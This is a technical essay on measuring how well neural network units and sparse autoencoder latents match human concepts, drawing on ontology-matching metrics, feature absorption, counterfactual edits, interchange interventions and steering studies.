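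When researchers generate inputs that contain a concept, they usually count every other input in the dataset as a negative, although some of those contain the concept too. One solution is to estimate recall from the generated inputs, estimate precision by asking people whether real inputs on which the unit fires contain the concept, and compute F1 from the two estimates.

### The same measures in ontology matching

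Ontology matchers that compare instances use many of the same formulas, often under other names. IoU is the Jaccard coefficient, and F1 is the Dice coefficient. *Learning to Map between Ontologies on the Semantic Web* (Doan, Madhavan and colleagues, 2002) describes GLUE, a matcher that estimates four probabilities for each pair of concepts: that a random item belongs to both, only the first, only the second, or neither. For the chatbot unit and the concept, the four values would be 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.93. GLUE then lets the user choose a formula, such as Jaccard for an exact match or a one-sided measure to find a broader category.

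GLUE has to estimate these probabilities because two university course catalogues, for example, rarely list the same courses. It trains a classifier on one catalogue's examples of a concept and applies it to the other catalogue, then does the same in reverse. *Instance-Based Ontology Matching by Instance Enrichment* (Schopman, Wang and colleagues, 2012) describes the shortage of items labelled in both vocabularies as the main obstacle to this kind of matching. Networks don't have this problem, but GLUE also assumes that the instances are a representative sample, and that assumption matters just as much for a probing dataset.

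When many items have labels from both vocabularies, simple measures can work well. The National Library of the Netherlands had 243,886 books that librarians had indexed with two separate vocabularies. *An Empirical Study of Instance-Based Ontology Matching* (Isaac, van der Meij and colleagues, 2007) ranked pairs of terms by five measures of overlap, and three Dutch speakers judged a sample of the pairs. Jaccard and a slightly corrected version of it were best at finding equivalent terms. More than 90% of the top 1,000 matches from the best measure were correct.

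Jaccard and the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how surprising the overlap would be if the terms were unrelated, had only 39% of their top 10,000 pairs in common. The log-likelihood ratio did worse than corrected Jaccard when only equivalent terms counted as correct, but slightly better when broader, narrower and related terms also counted.

Plain Jaccard also gives two terms a perfect score if both appear on the same single book and no others. The corrected version reduces the score of pairs that share few books. Isaac and colleagues also tried ignoring terms with fewer than ten books, which generally improved precision but lost some correct matches. A minimum count would make sense for SAE latents too, since one that fires on a single request has perfect precision.

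*Instance-based matching of large life science ontologies* (Kirsten, Thor and Rahm, 2007) adds Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement. In the chatbot example, a unit that fired on 500 random messages would agree with the labels on 90.5% of messages. The actual unit agrees on 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. Kappa equals the correlation here because the number of messages the unit fires on is the same as the number that contain the concept.

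### Concepts that coincide in the data

None of these measures can separate two concepts that appear in the same inputs. Kirsten and colleagues matched biological vocabularies by counting shared proteins. In their example, one human protein is linked both to a molecular function, the transport of certain substances, and to a genetic disorder, Dubin-Johnson syndrome. Shared proteins are good evidence that the function and the disorder are related, which is what the researchers wanted to find, but the two are different concepts.

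With vocabularies, a person can read the two names and notice the difference. Nothing similar would expose the mislabelled neuron in the X-ray example.

Partial overlap can also cause trouble. Suppose 480 of the 10,000 messages mention a symptom and ask for medical advice, 20 ask for advice without mentioning a symptom, and 20 mention a symptom without asking for anything. A unit that responds only to symptoms would have an F1 of 0.96 and an IoU of 0.92 as a detector of requests. A perfect request unit would score 1 on both, but a few dozen wrong labels could hide the difference.

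More messages of the same kind would make the scores more exact without helping much to separate the concepts. A better remedy is to collect or write inputs in which one concept appears without the other:

| Message | Request unit | Symptom unit | Unit that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've had a sore throat for a week. Should I get antibiotics?" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "Which vaccines should my daughter have before we travel?" | Fires | Silent | Silent |
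| "My back hurts, so I worked from home today." | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| "Can you translate this menu?" | Silent | Silent | Silent |

With 100 messages of each kind, the request unit still has an IoU of 1, but the symptom unit's IoU falls to 0.33 and its correlation with requests is exactly zero. The table also shows a unit that activates only when both concepts are present. This unit was hard to distinguish from the other two using the original messages.

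Sometimes the existing data are enough to show that a unit responds to something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. The neuron that responds only to the hospital looks like a pneumonia detector in the pooled X-rays, but its AUROC would be about 0.5 within either hospital. A researcher could also cover the metal token in the corner of each X-ray and see whether the activation changes.

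Specially chosen inputs can only rule out alternatives that somebody has thought of. They are also a poor guide to how often the unit will be wrong in practice, because half of them are requests and a quarter are near misses. A researcher therefore needs two sets of inputs, one chosen to separate the concepts and one drawn from the population in the specification.

### Choosing a metric

I would choose the metric according to what the match is for:

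| Use | Metric | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among units for one concept | Correlation, or F1 with a threshold for each unit | Check the leading candidates on inputs that separate similar concepts |
| Flagging messages automatically | Precision and recall at the threshold that will be used | Decide first which kind of mistake costs more |
| Ranking messages for a person to review | AUPRC, or precision among as many messages as the person can read | AUROC can look excellent when most of the top messages are wrong |
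| Comparing matches for different concepts | Correlation, alongside the score of a random unit | Rare concepts have lower chance levels on many metrics, and label noise affects them more |
| Using a unit on a new population | Recall and the false-alarm rate | Both may change if the new population has more near misses |

Accuracy isn't on the list. Yan and colleagues found in simulations that it converges fastest as the sample grows, but for rare concepts the value it converges to is nearly useless.

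The last row of the table needs a calculation, because precision depends on how common the concept is. The example unit fires on 60% of requests and on 2.1% of other messages. If those rates stayed the same, its precision would be 0.88 in a population where 20% of messages are requests and 0.22 in one where 1% are.

None of these metrics is enough for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by changing a unit, because they only compare the unit's activations with its inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's effect on the output as a separate question that may need different methods.

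## Handling partial overlap

A unit can be related to the concept and still have a low score. One unit might respond only to questions about drug doses and another to requests for advice on any subject, and both would have a low IoU with "request for medical advice". The dose unit could be useful in combination with others, but the general advice unit would first need something that separates medical requests from requests about other subjects, such as cooking.

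### Kinds of overlap

In these examples, 500 of 10,000 messages ask for medical advice.

| Case | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit narrower than the concept | Fires on questions about doses | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Unit broader than the concept | Fires on requests for any kind of advice | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Unit and concept cross | Fires on mentions of a symptom | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| One concept spread over several units | Separate units for doses, seeing a doctor and home remedies | High for each | Low for each, higher together |
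| Several concepts in one unit | Fires on medical advice and on song lyrics | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| No match | Fires at random on 2% of messages | 0.05 | 0.02 |

High precision with low recall suggests a unit narrower than the concept, and low precision with high recall suggests a broader one. If both are moderate, the unit and the concept probably overlap, but each also covers cases the other doesn't.

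The threshold can also produce these patterns. The chatbot unit from the discussion of thresholds would look narrow if it fired on the top 2% of messages and broad if it fired on the top 10%. To check, a researcher can compute the AUROC between the requests that the unit missed and the messages that aren't requests. If the threshold was too strict, the missed requests will still rank well above the other messages. If the unit really is narrower than the concept, the AUROC will be close to 0.5.

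Computing recall separately for each kind of request distinguishes a unit that represents a narrower concept from one that is unreliable. If 30% of the requests are about doses, a unit that fires on nearly every dose question and on no other request has an overall recall of about 0.30. An unreliable unit that fires on a random 30% of all requests has the same overall recall.

Precision and recall don't distinguish a broad unit from one that mixes several concepts, so somebody has to read the false alarms. If they are all requests for other advice, the unit is broader than the concept. If they are song lyrics, the unit has two unrelated meanings. Sometimes activation strength separates the meanings, for example when lyrics activate the unit only weakly. Klotz and colleagues disregard strength and count any activation above zero as firing, because they think a latent that encodes several concepts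 by strength hasn't separated them well enough.

### Combining several units

Suppose three latents cover different kinds of medical request and never fire on the same message.

| Unit | Requests found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 150 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Seeing a doctor | 125 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Home remedies | 100 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
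| Any of the three | 375 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Someone who searched only for the single best unit would find an IoU of 0.30 and might conclude that the network has no good match, even though the three units together match the concept well.

The gain depends on the units covering different requests. If all three found the same 150 requests but had separate false alarms, the set would have a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.30. Its F1 would be 0.45, slightly worse than the dose unit alone. Picking the three units with the best individual scores can therefore work badly, because they may find the same requests.

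Klotz and colleagues avoid this with a procedure that they call fully-binary matching pursuit:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the labelled examples of the concept.
2. Remove the examples on which it fires.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining examples. Firing on examples that the set already covers now counts against a latent.
4. Stop when another latent would no longer improve the F1 of the whole set, or when the set reaches its maximum size.

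They recommend choosing each latent by F₀.₅, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The dose unit has an F₀.₅ of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for a vaguer unit whose precision and recall are both 0.5. The vaguer unit has the higher F1, at 0.50 against the dose unit's 0.46, but F₀.₅ gives precision more weight than recall. That weighting makes sense for a set that fires whenever any member does, because adding units can raise recall but can't remove false alarms.

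Klotz and colleagues tested the procedure on photographs of birds, labelled for 312 attributes such as the colour or pattern of a body part, and on everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2. In the main comparison, on CLIP, sets of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents did for every type of SAE. But these sets matched the labels much less well than a linear probe trained on the same activations, so a few latents recovered only part of what the model encoded about the attributes.

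In JumpReLU SAEs, the best single latents for bird attributes became slightly worse as the SAE grew, while sets of latents mostly improved. This is consistent with larger SAEs dividing a concept among more latents.

### How adding units overfits the labels

Searching for three latents gives far more chances of a lucky match than searching for one, because an SAE with 16,384 latents contains about 733 billion different sets of three.

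Suppose somebody has labelled only 200 messages, of which 10 are requests, and every latent fires at random on 1% of messages. About ten of the 16,384 latents will fire on exactly two of the requests and nothing else. The best single latent will have an F1 of around 0.4. Three latents that fire on non-overlapping pairs of requests would together reach 0.75, and adding a few more could cover all ten requests with no false positives. On new messages, the set of three would have an F1 of about 0.04.

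Stopping when F1 no longer improves doesn't help here, because each latent that matches the labels by chance does improve F1 on the labelled messages. It is safer to choose the number of units using labelled examples that weren't used to select the units. When Klotz and colleagues compare a trained SAE with one that has random weights, they allow sets of the same size for both.

Using a large set of latents also loses their main advantage over probes, because using the labels to select 200 latents is in effect training a probe.

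### When "or" is the wrong combination

To motivate their method, Klotz and colleagues describe an SAE that represents "striped belly" with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. But their procedure joins latents with "or", which is wrong for this example. Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 300 show stripes somewhere, 600 show a belly, 180 show both, and 100 show a striped belly.

| Rule | Photographs on which it fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
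|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 300 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Stripes or belly | 720 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Stripes and belly | 180 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.71 |

The procedure would choose the stripe latent and stop, because its recall is already 1 and no other latent could raise it. Combining the stripe and belly latents with "and" works better, but the combination still fires on a bird with striped wings and a plain belly. This happens because the latents detect stripes and a belly separately and don't indicate whether the stripes are on the belly.

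Trying both "and" and "or" would help with concepts like this one, at the price of a larger search and more opportunities to overfit.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several narrower latents, such as the dose, doctor and home-remedy latents. In feature absorption, a general latent exists but fails to activate on some examples of the concept, because a more specific latent activates instead.

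A small calculation shows why training can favour absorption. Suppose the network represents "medical advice" by a direction m and "dose question" by a perpendicular direction d, both of length 1. Every dose question is also a request for medical advice, so its activations are m + d. An SAE can reconstruct them in two ways:

| Latents available | Active on a dose question | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
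| One for m, one for d | 2 | 2 |
| One for m, one for m and d combined | 1 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but training rewards an SAE for keeping most latents at zero, so it learns to use the combined latent. The medical advice latent then doesn't fire on dose questions, though it still fires on other requests.

If 150 of 500 medical requests concern doses, a latent that misses only those requests could have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70. A reader couldn't tell from these scores that the missed requests are all about doses. Anyone who used the latent to flag medical questions for review would miss every question about doses, including those about overdoses. Using it together with a latent for doses would catch these questions too.

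In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied how well SAE latents form hierarchies, in which a general "parent" such as "tennis" has specific "children" such as "tennis racket". They defined seven metrics that need no labels and applied them to SAEs trained on visual data. Some of these SAEs build a hierarchy explicitly, while in others it arises from training constraints.

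One metric measures how often the parent is active when the child is:

activation implication = P(parent active | child active)

If the "tennis racket" latent fires on 100 images and the "tennis" latent fires on 60 of them, the score is 0.6. This is also the racket latent's precision as a detector of whatever the tennis latent detects. Another metric, refinement frequency, measures how often at least one child latent is active when the parent is, which is the children's combined recall. Together, the two metrics apply the test for a set of units to the latents, using the parent's activations in place of a person's labels.

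Grandien and colleagues distinguish this "hard" absorption, in which the parent switches off, from a "soft" form in which it only weakens. In the following example, both latents are active on all four images:

| Image | "Tennis" activation | "Tennis racket" activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 |

Activation implication is a perfect 1, but the two activations have a correlation of −1. A threshold of 2.5 for "tennis" would exclude image D, which has the strongest evidence of a tennis racket. Grandien and colleagues therefore also measure the correlation between a parent and its most active child.

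The latents generally offered a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically reduced the hierarchies' quality. Absorption therefore affects more than a few latents, and a researcher who finds a promising general latent should look for narrower latents that fire when it doesn't. A good hierarchy wouldn't prove that any of its latents matches a particular person's concept, since the metrics use no labels.

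### Relations other than equivalence

Ontology matchers can record partial overlap in the relation they assign to each correspondence. OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* (2025) introduces a track that tests whether matchers can choose the right relation among equivalence, superclass, subclass, overlap and disjointness.

The results were poor. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues evaluated five matchers on ten datasets, including five pairings of industrial product classifications:

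| Classifications | Reference correspondences | Share that are equivalences | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 3,678 | 64% | 44.1% |
| eClass and GPC | 12,895 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 19,620 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| GPC and UNSPSC, extended | 28,580 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 57,786 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The matchers did tolerably only where most of the reference correspondences were equivalences. In the GPC and UNSPSC pairing, 90% of the reference correspondences are overlaps, and a matcher that proposes only equivalences can find at most 1.3% of the total. On the other five datasets, which cover subjects such as diseases and groceries, the best average F1 was 30.7%.

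This failure is less discouraging for work on networks because a researcher with labelled inputs can measure how far a unit and a concept contain each other, while an ontology matcher usually has to infer the relation from names and structure.

### Partial credit

Ordinary precision and recall treat a nearly correct correspondence as completely wrong. Relaxed precision and recall, which Ehrig and Euzenat proposed in 2005, replace the count of correct matches with a sum of closeness scores between 0 and 1:

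relaxed precision = total closeness / number of proposed correspondences

relaxed recall = total closeness / number of reference correspondences

If a matcher proposes four correspondences, and two are exact, one has a closeness of 0.5 and one is unrelated, its relaxed precision is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. Counting only the exact correspondences would give 0.50.

Semantic precision counts a proposed correspondence as correct if it follows logically from the reference and the two ontologies. Semantic recall counts a reference correspondence as found if it follows from the proposals. For example, Person might be equivalent to Human in the reference, and Author might be a subclass of Person in the first ontology. A matcher that proposes only "Author is narrower than Human" then has an ordinary precision of 0 but a semantic precision of 1. Its semantic recall is 0 because the equivalence doesn't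 follow from its proposal.

Relaxed scores are easy to apply to networks, where IoU could measure closeness. Semantic scores are harder to apply because they depend on what follows logically from axioms, and a network's units have no axioms.

The beyond-equivalence track has its own form of partial credit, called isAmong, which compares the classes below the proposed answer with those below the correct one. If the correct class has four descendants and the matcher picks a broader class with ten, including those four, its answer has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1. On the five non-industrial datasets, using isAmong reversed the ranking of LogMap and its variant LogMap-Bio, raising LogMap's average F1 from 21.7% to 30.6% and lowering LogMap-Bio's from 30.7% to 27.3%.

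### Complex correspondences

Sometimes a term has no single counterpart but corresponds to a combination of terms, which is called a complex correspondence. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues give the example of "accepted paper" in one conference ontology, which is equivalent to "paper that has a decision, and the decision is acceptance" in another. The three latents joined by "or" are also a complex correspondence.

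Current matchers are bad at finding complex correspondences. In 2025, Matcha was the only participant on the main conference dataset, which uses three ontologies and a reference that experts agreed on. None of the complex correspondences it produced was correct, partly because of their form. All of them were intersections, and some intersected a class directly with a property, which the required format doesn't allow.

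On other datasets, the organisers gave proposed answers partial credit, with more credit when fewer changes were needed to make them correct. They represented answers either as graphs or as trees. For one pair of conference ontologies, Matcha's F1 was 0.59 with graphs and 0 with trees. CANARD, a system from 2020, scored about 0.25 with both methods on a version of the task that included instances. The organisers suggest that Matcha did well with graphs partly because it proposed many simple matches, which the graph method also counts.

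The 2025 campaign also added biomedical tasks in which one term corresponds to a combination of terms from several ontologies. An enlarged heart, for instance, combines a term for size with a term for an organ. Silva, Faria and Pesquita (2025), in *CMOMgen*, argue that simple equivalences can't fully integrate ontologies that are related but cover different things. Detailed counts from OAEI (2025) show whether Matcha at least chose the right ingredients:

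| Source ontology | Sets of classes compared | Exactly right | No classes in common | F1 with graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human phenotypes | 5,987 | 14% | 38% | 0.47 |
| Mammalian phenotypes | 10,122 | 24% | 33% | 0.53 |
| Worm phenotypes | 962 | 6% | 41% | 0.55 |

Most of the remaining sets contained some of the right classes but missed others or included extra ones. The worm task had the fewest exactly right sets but the highest F1, so F1 can be fairly good even when almost no sets are exactly right. Similarly, a set of latents could have a high F1 because it covers the common kinds of request, without being complete.

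### Allowing the answer "no match"

A matcher that must return a unit for every concept will return a wrong one whenever a concept has no matching unit. If only 60 of 100 concepts have a matching unit, at least 40 of the matches will be wrong.

| Result | Always names a unit | May answer "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right unit | 50 | 45 |
| Names a wrong unit although a right one exists | 10 | 4 |
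| Names a unit although none is right | 40 | 6 |
| Correctly answers "no match" | 0 | 34 |
| Wrongly answers "no match" | 0 | 11 |

When the method can answer "no match", 82% of the units it names are correct, up from 50%, but it finds 75% of the existing matches, down from 83%. Testing only the 60 concepts that have a match would show only the drop and make the more cautious method look worse.

One task in OAEI's new defence and security track allows the answer "NIL", meaning no match. The task covers two pairs of ontologies and provides 50 candidates for each query, one of which is always "NIL" (OAEI, 2026). In a separate competition proposed for 2027, BioKG-Align's *Biomedical ontology alignment as typed link prediction*, systems rank pairs of a candidate and a relation, and get full credit only if both are right. Combining the two ideas would suit networks well. A researcher could rank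 "latent A, equivalent", "latent A, narrower" and "no match" in one list.

It is hard to verify that a concept has no match, because a search can miss one. In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026) ran LogMap on 1,653 pairs of ontologies and found no correspondences in 1,006 of them. Some of those pairs probably have nothing in common, but LogMap may have missed matches in others. They also compared several matchers on eight selected pairs and checked the results by hand. For a NATO data model and an ontology for mobile applications, LogMap proposed 199 correspondences that no other system found, and 97% of them were correct. Someone relying on the other systems would have wrongly concluded that those entities had no match.

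Dilworth and colleagues built their reference from the matchers' combined output, so they call it partial and warn that it favours systems similar to those matchers. Researchers who report "no match" for a network should state whether they searched sets of units as well as single units.

### Recording a partial match

"Latent 4,127: medical advice, 0.72" would leave out most of what a later user needs. A fuller record of the three latents might look like this:

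| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concept | Request for medical advice |
| Units | Latents for doses, seeing a doctor and home remedies, joined by "or" |
| Relation | Narrower than the concept |
| Share of firings that are requests | 375 of 395 (precision 0.95) |
| Share of requests found | 375 of 500 (recall 0.75) |
| Uncovered cases | 125 requests, all about vaccines or diet |
| False alarms | 20 messages, mostly about medicines for pets |
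| Search | Layers, number of latents, largest set allowed, thresholds and probing dataset |

A high F1 alone doesn't justify labeling the relation "equivalent", because the missed cases may be concentrated in particular topics. These latents have an overall recall of 0.75, but they find all the requests about doses, doctors and remedies and none of those about vaccines or diet. If half the requests to a travel clinic's chatbot concerned vaccines, the same latents would miss at least half of all requests.

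## Testing a match by consistency and by intervention

Two matches can look convincing separately but contradict each other. Ontology researchers check for this by merging the two vocabularies, treating the matches as true, and running a reasoner, which is a program that derives logical consequences. A neural network has no axioms for a reasoner to use, but researchers can test a match by changing the network's inputs or activations and observing the effect.

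### Coherence and conservativity

A set of matches is coherent if every class that could have members before the ontologies were merged still can afterwards. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, a study from November 2026, matched the Information Exchange Standard (IES), a UK government vocabulary, to 13 other ontologies, including the Building Topology Ontology (BOT). A matcher proposed that the IES and BOT classes for elements, buildings, storeys and spaces were equivalent.

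The two ontologies use "element" differently. In IES it is a very general class that includes buildings. In BOT it means a component of a building, and nothing can be both an element and a zone. Buildings, storeys and spaces are zones. Accepting all four matches therefore makes every building an element and also rules out that any building is one. The repair went as follows:

1. With all four equivalences in place, eight classes could no longer have members.
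2. An automatic step weakened three of the matches, so that every IES building was a BOT building but not the other way round, and likewise for storeys and spaces. BOT's three classes became possible again, because they could contain things that IES leaves out. Five IES classes remained impossible.
3. A reviewer rejected the match between the two "element" classes and linked BOT's class to the IES class for built entities instead. No impossible classes remained.

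The reasoner could not have identified the wrong match by itself, because dropping the other three matches, which were reasonable, would also have restored coherence. A program that deletes as few matches as possible would have made the right choice here. But if the matcher had proposed only "element" and "building", deleting either one would have restored coherence.

A set of matches is conservative if it creates no new subclass relation between two classes of the same ontology. Suppose one shop lists Book and Audiobook as separate classes, and another lists Audiobook under Publication. Matching Book to Publication and Audiobook to Audiobook implies that every audiobook in the first shop is a book, a relation missing from that shop's catalogue. Recording Book as narrower than Publication removes the implication. A violation isn't always an error, because the first shop may have left out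 an obvious relation.

The study compared two ways of cleaning up the matcher's output, which contained only matches that had passed a confidence threshold. In certification, a program compares the classes above each matched pair and weakens any match that the two hierarchies don't support. In review, a person reads the definitions.

| Matches used | New subclass relations | Newly impossible classes |
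|---|---|---|
| Matcher's output | 526 | 97 |
| After certification only | 0 | 57 |
| After review only | 73 | 89 |
| After both | 0 | 52 |

Certification weakened 56 of the matcher's 90 proposals. It removed every new subclass relation, as expected from its design, but it couldn't detect that "element" had two meanings. The reasoner then accepted or rejected each pair's matches as a whole. Of the 12 pairs with any overlap, 11 passed after both steps. All 52 remaining impossible classes came from the twelfth pair, where one match linked an IES class to a class that was already impossible in its own ontology.

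Passing a consistency check is weak evidence for a match when the ontologies contain few statements that the match could contradict. The study matched the IES class "floor", a surface that people walk on, to a class for the levels of a building in an ontology called Brick. That pair passed, and the mistake appeared only when the study merged three sets of building matches, because BOT's rule about elements and zones then made five Brick classes impossible. The two different "Event" classes described earlier also remained matched after certification, because no axiom in either ontology rules out the match.

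OAEI's 2025 results show how often matchers ignore these tests. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that only four of 11 systems produced a coherent alignment on the anatomy task. All four were versions of LogMap, which repairs its own matches. Matcha had the best F-measure but was not coherent, and neither was LSMatch, although 95% of its matches were correct. On the 21 pairs of conference ontologies, the counts were:

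| System | F-measure | Incoherent alignments | Conservativity violations | Consistency violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 7 | 111 | 107 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 9 | 90 | 115 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 8 | 101 | 136 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 3 | 81 | 39 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 3 | 97 | 18 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

LogMap avoided incoherence with almost no loss in F-measure. LSMatch had even fewer violations, but largely because it proposes few matches, and proposing none would avoid violations entirely.

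### Consistency among units

Subclass relations suggest a similar test for networks. If one unit matches "dog" and another matches "animal", the animal unit should fire whenever the dog unit does. The violation rate is the share of the dog unit's firings on which it doesn't, or 1 minus the activation implication that Grandien and colleagues use for latents. For 10,000 photographs, the counts might be:

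| | Animal unit fires | Animal unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit fires | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Dog unit silent | 1,660 | 7,940 | 9,600 |

The violation rate is 60/400, or 15%. If the two units were unrelated, it would be about 80%, because the animal unit does not fire on 80% of photographs. The rate means little without the totals, because an animal unit that fired on every photograph would have a rate of zero.

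Explaining the violations requires labels, although computing their rate does not. Suppose 40 of the 60 photographs show dogs and the other 20 show no animal. Then the animal unit missed 40 dogs, and the dog unit fired wrongly on 20 photographs. Such errors are ordinary for two fairly good matches. The dog unit has a precision of 0.95, and the animal unit fires on 89% of the dogs that the dog unit detects. If the 40 missed dogs were all greyhounds, a likely explanation would be feature absorption, in which a greyhound latent fires in place of the general animal latent.

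Violations can also occur because the network doesn't organise concepts as people do. It might treat whales as fish, or have no general representation of animals. In that case the assumption behind the test is wrong, and the dog match may still be good. A probe trained to recognise animals can help to distinguish these explanations. If it works on the greyhounds, the problem is probably the chosen latent, but if it fails as well, the network may not group greyhounds with other animals.

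Rules about disjoint classes need more care. No dog is a cat, but a photograph can show both, so units for "dog" and "cat" may fire together without breaking the rule.

Units can also be consistent with each other and all be wrong. In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) used drawings of 50 classes of invented birds, each defined by a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, tail and feet. They trained models to name the parts, and accepted a class only if the named parts fitted that class and no other. The training images left out ten classes but included every part. With two standard models, they accepted a class for 46% of the images of those ten classes, and 93% to 94% of the accepted classes were wrong.

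The models had learned which parts usually occur together, so when given an unfamiliar combination, they often reported the parts of a familiar bird instead. Those parts fitted the definitions perfectly. When a separate reader received only a crop of each part, the system accepted a class for 52% of the images and was wrong in 0.4% of those cases. The improvement was much smaller on real traffic signs, where 67% of the accepted classes were still wrong. Agreement between units is therefore much stronger evidence when the units don't share a shortcut.

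### Changing the input

Rewriting an input so that only the concept changes can test a match as well as produce negative examples. For example, changing "My back hurts, so I worked from home" to "My back hurts. Should I see a doctor?" should make a unit for medical advice start to fire. Since this edit also adds a question, a second edit should add a question about something else, such as "My back hurts. What time is the match?" A unit that fires on both edited messages may only detect questions.

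Klotz and colleagues ran this kind of test on the latents they had matched to image labels. They used an image-editing model to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, changing a solid breast to a spotted one, for example, while keeping the same bird, pose and background. They also made 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one kind of object disappears.

The score is the average change in the latents for the added attribute minus the average change in those for the removed one. Suppose 100 pictures are edited to replace "solid" with "spotted". The "spotted" latents fire on 10 of the original pictures and 70 of the edited ones, a change of +0.60. The "solid" latents fire on 80 of the originals and 30 of the edited ones, a change of −0.50. The score is 0.60 − (−0.50), or 1.10, out of a maximum of 2. Edits to scenes only remove objects, so the maximum score for scenes is 1.

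SAEs with random weights scored close to zero, as they should. Among trained SAEs, those that matched the labels better also responded better to the edits for birds, but not for scenes, where the correlation was close to zero for sets of latents and negative for single latents. TopK SAEs matched the bird labels better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A researcher who chose the size by matching score alone would have picked one at which the latents responded poorly to the attributes they supposedly represented.

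For example, one latent was matched to "sports ball". The four pictures that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. Removing the ball from a tennis picture would probably leave such a latent active.

The edits were imperfect too. People rejected 36% of the scene pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object remained. Latents for attributes that an edit should not have changed still switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this drift low, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Because of the drift, though, the response to a single edited picture is weak evidence of a match.

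### Changing the unit

A unit can respond correctly to every edit without having any influence on the output. To test its influence, a researcher has to change the unit itself. The simplest way is to switch it off. But as the X-ray example showed, a drop in the predicted probability of pneumonia would be consistent with either name for the neuron. A stricter test needs a hypothesis that also predicts when the output should stay the same.

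Suppose a chatbot seems to follow a simple rule: it adds a warning to see a doctor if the user asks for medical advice, unless the user is a doctor. A researcher thinks that a certain unit represents "request for medical advice". In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one message, the source, and records the unit's activation. The researcher then runs it on another message, the base, and replaces the unit's activation with the recorded one. Everything else about the base message stays as it was. The rule predicts:

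| Base message | Source message | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Not a request, user not a doctor | Request | Warning |
| Not a request, user is a doctor | Request | No warning |
| Request, user not a doctor | Not a request | No warning |
| Request, user not a doctor | Another request | Warning |

The second row distinguishes the hypothesis from a cruder one. A unit that simply triggers the warning would produce it for doctors as well.

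Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the rule. If 870 of 1,000 swaps agree, the accuracy is 0.87. This figure needs a baseline, because even if a unit has no effect on the output, the output would agree with the rule whenever the rule predicts no change. If the rule predicts no change for half of the swaps, such a unit could score 0.50. Reporting the two kinds of swap separately is more informative. For example, the output might agree with the rule in 380 of 500 swaps that should change it and 490 of 500 that shouldn't.

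Geiger, Lu and colleagues place this test within a broader theory in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A simple rule is a causal abstraction of a network if swapping the matched units always has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables in the rule. For the chatbot, testing this would also require finding a unit for "the user is a doctor" and swapping both units. Real networks rarely follow a simple rule every time. When they don't, the rule is an approximate causal abstraction, and the accuracy measures how close the approximation is on the messages tested.

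### Do units that detect a concept also steer it?

Steering means changing a unit to make the output express a concept. The unit that best detects a concept is often not the best one for steering.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a latent's weights most strongly promote. The input score measures how many of the tokens that activate the latent are among these 20, and the output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes them more likely. Few latents scored high on both. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones. A latent that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A latent that promoted "hair" had an input score of zero, but amplifying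 it made the model write fluent sentences about someone's hair.

Choosing latents by output score improved steering on the AxBench benchmark, which rates the resulting text from 0 to 2. The rating rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The study reports a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's original SAE results, which were lower than the study's own unfiltered ones. Asking the model to mention the concept, instead of steering it, scored about 1.07.

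Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a closer link between detection and steering. They matched latents to the tags users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, using a version of F1 that strongly penalises false alarms. On several forums, the best-matching latents steered about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes the model with a small set of extra weights. Also filtering the latents by output score made only a modest difference.

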